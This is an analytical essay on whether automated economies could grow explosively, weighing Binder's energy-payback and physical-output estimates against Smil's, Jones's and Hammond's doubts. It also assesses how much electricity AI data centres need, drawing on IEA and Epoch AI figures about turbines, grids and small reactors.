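Binder measures physical output, not gross world product, and does not try to convert one into the other. If machines made steel and trucks extremely cheap, doubling the quantity produced would much less than double its value. His figures support a claim about how much an automated economy could build, which is weaker than a claim of explosive growth as economists define it.

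Growth would also be slower in the first years than in the table, because today's economy makes few of the machine tools and robots that rapid growth needs. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, growing 19% a year, and then two years to double again. The switch away from oil would happen in the same period, and replacing fossil fuels throughout the economy would raise electricity demand by about 40%.

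### Energy payback

In 2021, a reader of Davidson's report asked him about the link between growth and energy use. Davidson replied that he had not looked into it in depth. He guessed that explosive growth would bring large rises in both energy use and energy efficiency, with solar panels spreading across the world's deserts.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines energy through its payback time, T, the number of years a power source needs to return the energy spent on building it. If builders spend a share s of all energy on new power sources, then, ignoring wear, supply grows at

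growth = s/T

Explosive growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuously compounded rate of 0.262. If a power source takes one year to produce as much energy as was used to build it, growth at this rate takes 26% of all energy produced. If it takes more than about 3.8 years, such growth is impossible, because even using all the energy produced to build new power sources would not be enough. This limit holds however clever the AI is, unless it finds a way to shorten that time.

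Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. After counting the energy used by all the suppliers, Binder gets a payback time of 1.57 years for an electricity industry built from large solar farms, so growing 30% a year would take 41% of its output. That payback time excludes batteries, but Binder's growth rates put an upper limit on it with batteries included. In the table's last row, an economy running on solar power and four-hour batteries could grow at a continuous rate of 0.37 a year. An economy can't grow faster than its power supply, so the payback time must be below 1/0.37, or 2.7 years. At 2.7 years, growing 30% a year would take 71% of all electricity, and four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night.

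Present technology therefore passes the test, though possibly by a small margin. Smil is right to single out energy. In Binder's solar-powered economy, the steel industry can produce enough steel to replace its own plant and supply chain in about 19 days, while the electricity industry takes more than a year and a half to do the equivalent. No other industry Binder lists takes longer than a month. But energy isn't the only constraint. In a version of the economy that still uses fossil fuels, making all energy free would raise the maximum continuous growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

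Binder also describes a solar power system that could generate the energy used to build it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, in about ten days. It uses thin plastic film that lasts a year, compared with about 25 years for today's solar installations. Nobody has built it. The film needs a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would have to work for a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Smil's warnings about breakthroughs apply fully to this design, but not to the one-year doubling, which needs no new energy technology. Binder's data also support Smil on improvement rates. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

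### Robots, permits and tasks that resist automation

All these estimates assume an economy that already has AGI and capable robots. Binder thinks current AI is not close to AGI. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood".

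Binder argues that capable robots would follow soon after AGI, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have learned spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, but only where nobody could be present, such as around radioactive material. This shows that the machines can do the work, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder expects a mass-produced robot to cost about $30,000 and to recover that cost in six weeks by replacing labour worth $30 an hour. He writes in his article that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference to growth. But in his own technical post, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours.

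Construction delays are another weak point. Binder's main estimate assumes that new structures wait six months on average before they become useful. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With average waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment, his continuous growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, still well above the threshold. But the calculation doesn't cover a mine or power line that waits ten years for a permit. An economy growing at 30% a year would become 14 times larger in that time.

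Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report in 2021, doubts that more machines would help with everything people want. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he points out that adding self-driving cars doesn't get anyone across town faster and may make the traffic worse. When one activity becomes very productive, its price falls and the economy comes to depend on whatever hasn't improved. Farming was once about half of American GDP and is now a couple of percent, even though one combine harvester can harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Jones counts electricity and mining among the activities that improve slowly. They are weaker examples than travel, because a second power station does double the electricity.

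Jones and Davidson disagree about how much a bottleneck would cost. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise. A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper helps to explain the gap. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of

f^(1/ρ)

when everyone keeps their old job, where ρ is a negative number that moves further below zero as tasks become harder to substitute for one another. Davidson used ρ = −½, and 0.5 to the power −2 is 4. If workers can leave the automated tasks for the remaining ones, the factor is 1/f times larger, or eightfold in this example. Even if no task could substitute for any other, moving workers would double output. Jones's 50% is therefore plausible only if most of the displaced workers can't do the jobs that remain.

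Binder uses the same reasoning when he writes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply when labour is the scarce input, but not when the scarce input is a permit or a rich ore deposit, which are closer to the constraints Smil has in mind.

Jones called 30% growth very unlikely but conceded that a limited period of it, such as a decade, was "more plausible". Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), also expects a temporary acceleration. He pictures AI spreading through the economy in a series of S-curves that add up to a dramatic acceleration, which ends sooner the faster it goes. This is close to Smil's view of growth. Hammond is far more optimistic about AI than Smil, but even he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. Erdil and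 Besiroglu had cited China, which grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its fastest, as evidence that capital can expand quickly. Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower base. He also doubts that existing institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace the forecasters describe.

Binder argues that, despite political resistance, some country would allow the robots and grow rich. Growth in gross world product would then depend on how fast that country grew. If the country began with a tenth of world output and grew at 30% a year while everyone else continued at 3%, world growth would be less than 6% in the first year and would take about 12 years to reach 20%. If the country's output instead doubled every year, world growth would pass 30% in about two years.

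## Electricity for AI data centres

The growth estimates above start from an economy that already has capable AI and robots. Smil's most direct statement on AI and energy concerns the years before that, when companies need electricity to train and run AI. He made it in early 2026, in a webinar for Fundación Bankinter, a Spanish foundation that promotes innovation. The foundation's written account, *Vaclav Smil*, mostly paraphrases him.

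### Smil's argument

Smil denies that a global energy transition has begun. The world generates more solar and wind power than ever, but it also burns more coal, oil and gas than ever. In the most cited forecasts, the United States adds about 50 gigawatts of capacity for AI by 2030 and the world as a whole adds about 100. A gigawatt is roughly the constant electricity use of a city of a million people in a rich country, so the American addition alone would be like connecting 50 such cities to the grid within a few years.

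Data centres cluster near large cities and wherever land and power are available, so a few regions take most of the load. The United States has no truly national grid and is slow to build power lines and power stations. China builds them much faster. Smil attributes this to an authoritarian government that can override objections, and says he would not want to live under one just to build faster.

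Smil thinks wind and solar can't meet this demand alone because they are intermittent and storage on the necessary scale doesn't exist. Gas turbines are the quickest option, since the technology is mature and crews can install them in months. Small modular reactors, which are fission reactors built in standard units, will come too late, and none operates commercially in the West. Regulators take years to approve a reactor and few people want one next to their homes, although engineers know how to build them and France gets more than 70% of its electricity from them. He expects no commercial fusion power before 2045 or 2050, based on the schedule of ITER, the international experimental reactor.

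Supplying 50 gigawatts would take 1,000 reactors of 50 megawatts each, not the thousands given in the foundation's account. Some small designs produce about 300 megawatts, and only 167 of those would be needed. Building even 167 by 2030 is unrealistic for countries that are starting from zero.

Smil treats these numbers as uncertain. He thinks people can make estimates a year or two ahead but considers anything five years out highly speculative, which includes most of the 2030 forecasts he quotes. Chips will become more efficient, but by an unknown amount, and he expects a significant fraction of the projected demand to turn out to be hype. He also says the world has no general shortage of energy, because oil and gas are plentiful and anyone with money can buy them. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that there isn't enough gas for such a rapid rise in demand, unless he means a shortage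 of pipelines and turbines.

Smil expects delays, extra costs and more burning of fossil fuels, but he doesn't predict that AI will run out of power and stop. His remedy is to waste less energy elsewhere. Triple-glazed windows, for instance, cut a building's energy losses by 30 to 40%, but only 2% of American households have them.

### Demand so far

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. It projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Their average power demand would rise from 55 gigawatts to 108.

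The increase of 53 gigawatts is about half the 100 gigawatts Smil quotes, but his figure is for capacity, and data centres rarely draw all the power they have arranged to use. The two estimates agree if new data centres use about half their capacity on average.

His American figure is not exaggerated either. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the electricity research institute EPRI and the AI research group Epoch AI, projected that American AI capacity would grow from around 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forecast in 2025 that the country's AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

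Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, extends the same trend to 2035. Another tenfold rise would take American AI to 500 gigawatts, more electricity than the whole country now buys. But the starting figure of 5 gigawatts looks too low. Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres worldwide at about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and a large part of that is in the United States. If the American share was 15 gigawatts, reaching 50 by 2030 would require a little more than a threefold rise. A second rise of the same proportion would bring the load to about 170 gigawatts in 2035, which is still enormous but only a third of Horton's figure.

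The IEA expects growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres to slow. Their use rose 50% in 2025, and the projected tripling by 2030 implies growth of about 25% a year. Investment is booming, but the agency thinks equipment shortages make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

### Turbines, grids and reactors

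Smil was right that developers would turn to gas, but he overestimated how quickly they could get turbines. Installing a turbine may take months, but buyers now wait about five years for delivery, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, notes on the full IEA report by a reviewer of the agency's previous one. The wait for transformers is two to three years. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, though data centres did not directly cause the increase. Manufacturers are wary of building many new factories because demand may not last.

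Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires extra equipment. An AI data centre's electricity use can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and a site without a grid connection must handle these swings and any breakdowns with its own equipment. The IEA estimates that developers must install 30 to 70% more gas capacity than the site's demand. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, nearly all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030.

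American developers added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage in 2025, while China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar alone, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The American additions would supply much less than the 50 gigawatts Smil says data centres need, because batteries generate no electricity and solar panels produce none at night. If the new equipment delivers a fifth of its rated capacity on average, five years of building at this rate would provide about 53 gigawatts of steady power. That would meet the data centres' needs only if nobody else used any of it and no old power stations closed.

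Small reactors are on the schedule Smil expected. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of them, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements show interest and may help developers raise money, but the reactors don't exist yet. Google doesn't expect its first, from Kairos, until 2030, according to OraCore's *AI's real bottleneck is power, not chips*.

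Many of the planned data centres don't exist yet. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, of more than 9 planned by 2029, although crews were building at six more sites. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, the 140 data centres proposed in Britain would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the whole country uses at its peak. Developers will clearly not build all of them. Lists of proposals are therefore poor evidence of a coming power crisis, and the gap between plans and working sites fits Smil's view that much of the projected demand is hype.

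### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Epoch AI is more optimistic than Smil. Its early study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* treated power as one of four possible limits on training larger models and concluded that rapid growth could continue to the end of the decade. In December 2025 the group argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. *The real bottleneck*, a newsletter that draws on this work, gives the main reasons: the United States can build gas and solar power quickly, and companies spending so much on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

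The costs support the last point. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At full power, it would use 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so a steep premium of $50 per megawatt-hour would cost about $440 million a year. If the owner spreads the initial cost over ten years, the premium adds about 9% to the yearly total, and the percentage would be smaller if the chips wore out sooner. Leaving the data centre idle would cost far more.

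Money is less effective at resolving a turbine shortage, because when one company pays more for a turbine, another waits longer, and total supply stays the same until manufacturers expand. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, much less than the current wait for a turbine.

Companies can also avoid relying on one crowded grid by spreading the work over several regions. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, or a little over 0.8 gigawatts each, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Running AI models now takes more energy than training them, and is easier to divide among many smaller data centres.

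Both sides largely agree on what is scarce. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. This is close to Smil's view that energy is available to anyone who can pay, while grids and permits lag behind. They disagree mostly about how long the delays will last, and the IEA's projections suggest years rather than decades. A shortage of the high-speed memory used in AI chips is also holding AI back. The IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027, so some data centres with enough power could still lack chips.

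### Cheaper AI, more electricity

Smil's remark about efficiency might suggest that better technology will shrink the problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

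Prices are only a rough guide to energy use, because they include profits and investors may be subsidising some of them. Roodman and Bye also found that the price decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to less than fivefold two years later. But energy use per task has also fallen quickly, by at least tenfold a year according to the IEA.

Total use still rose, because

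electricity used = electricity per task × number of tasks

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If electricity per task fell to a tenth over the same period, the number of tasks rose about 15-fold. This estimate is rough because some of the electricity went into training and many tasks were harder than the year before. Major AI providers reported only a threefold rise in active users, so most of the increase probably came from each user asking for more. Writing software with an AI agent or generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

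Companies also use efficiency gains to build more capable systems, as well as to save money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold. So far, electricity demand has risen even as chips and software have improved, so Smil can't count on these improvements to bring the forecasts down.

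Efficiency gains weaken the link between electricity and what AI can accomplish. If data centres got no extra power next year but energy per task fell tenfold again, they could do ten times as many of today's tasks. An electricity shortage that would badly damage a steelmaker might only slow an AI company, particularly one running existing models rather than training a much larger one.

### Before and after capable AI

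A power shortage of this kind could delay AI that can replace workers, and any growth that follows. A three-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI by 2030 but would hardly change Davidson's odds, which cover the period to 2100. The number of AI systems may not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million advanced AI agents at once, if data centres have enough electricity. The top of that range is about the size of the American workforce.

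A limit on growth after AI arrives would have to come from the energy supply of the whole economy, and data centres use only a small part of it. They account for less than 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030. World electricity demand grew 3% in 2025, far below the 19% a year Binder expects in the first years of an automated economy.

The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035. But it assumes that the gains come mostly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, which use little energy per dollar of output. Robots building factories, mines and more robots would use far more, so growth forecasters can take little reassurance from this estimate.

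Today's shortages don't prove that such growth is impossible. Turbines are scarce partly because manufacturers hesitate to expand, and automated factories could make expansion much cheaper and quicker. But power lines would still need approval and reactors would still need local consent, so those delays could outlast the shortage of machines.
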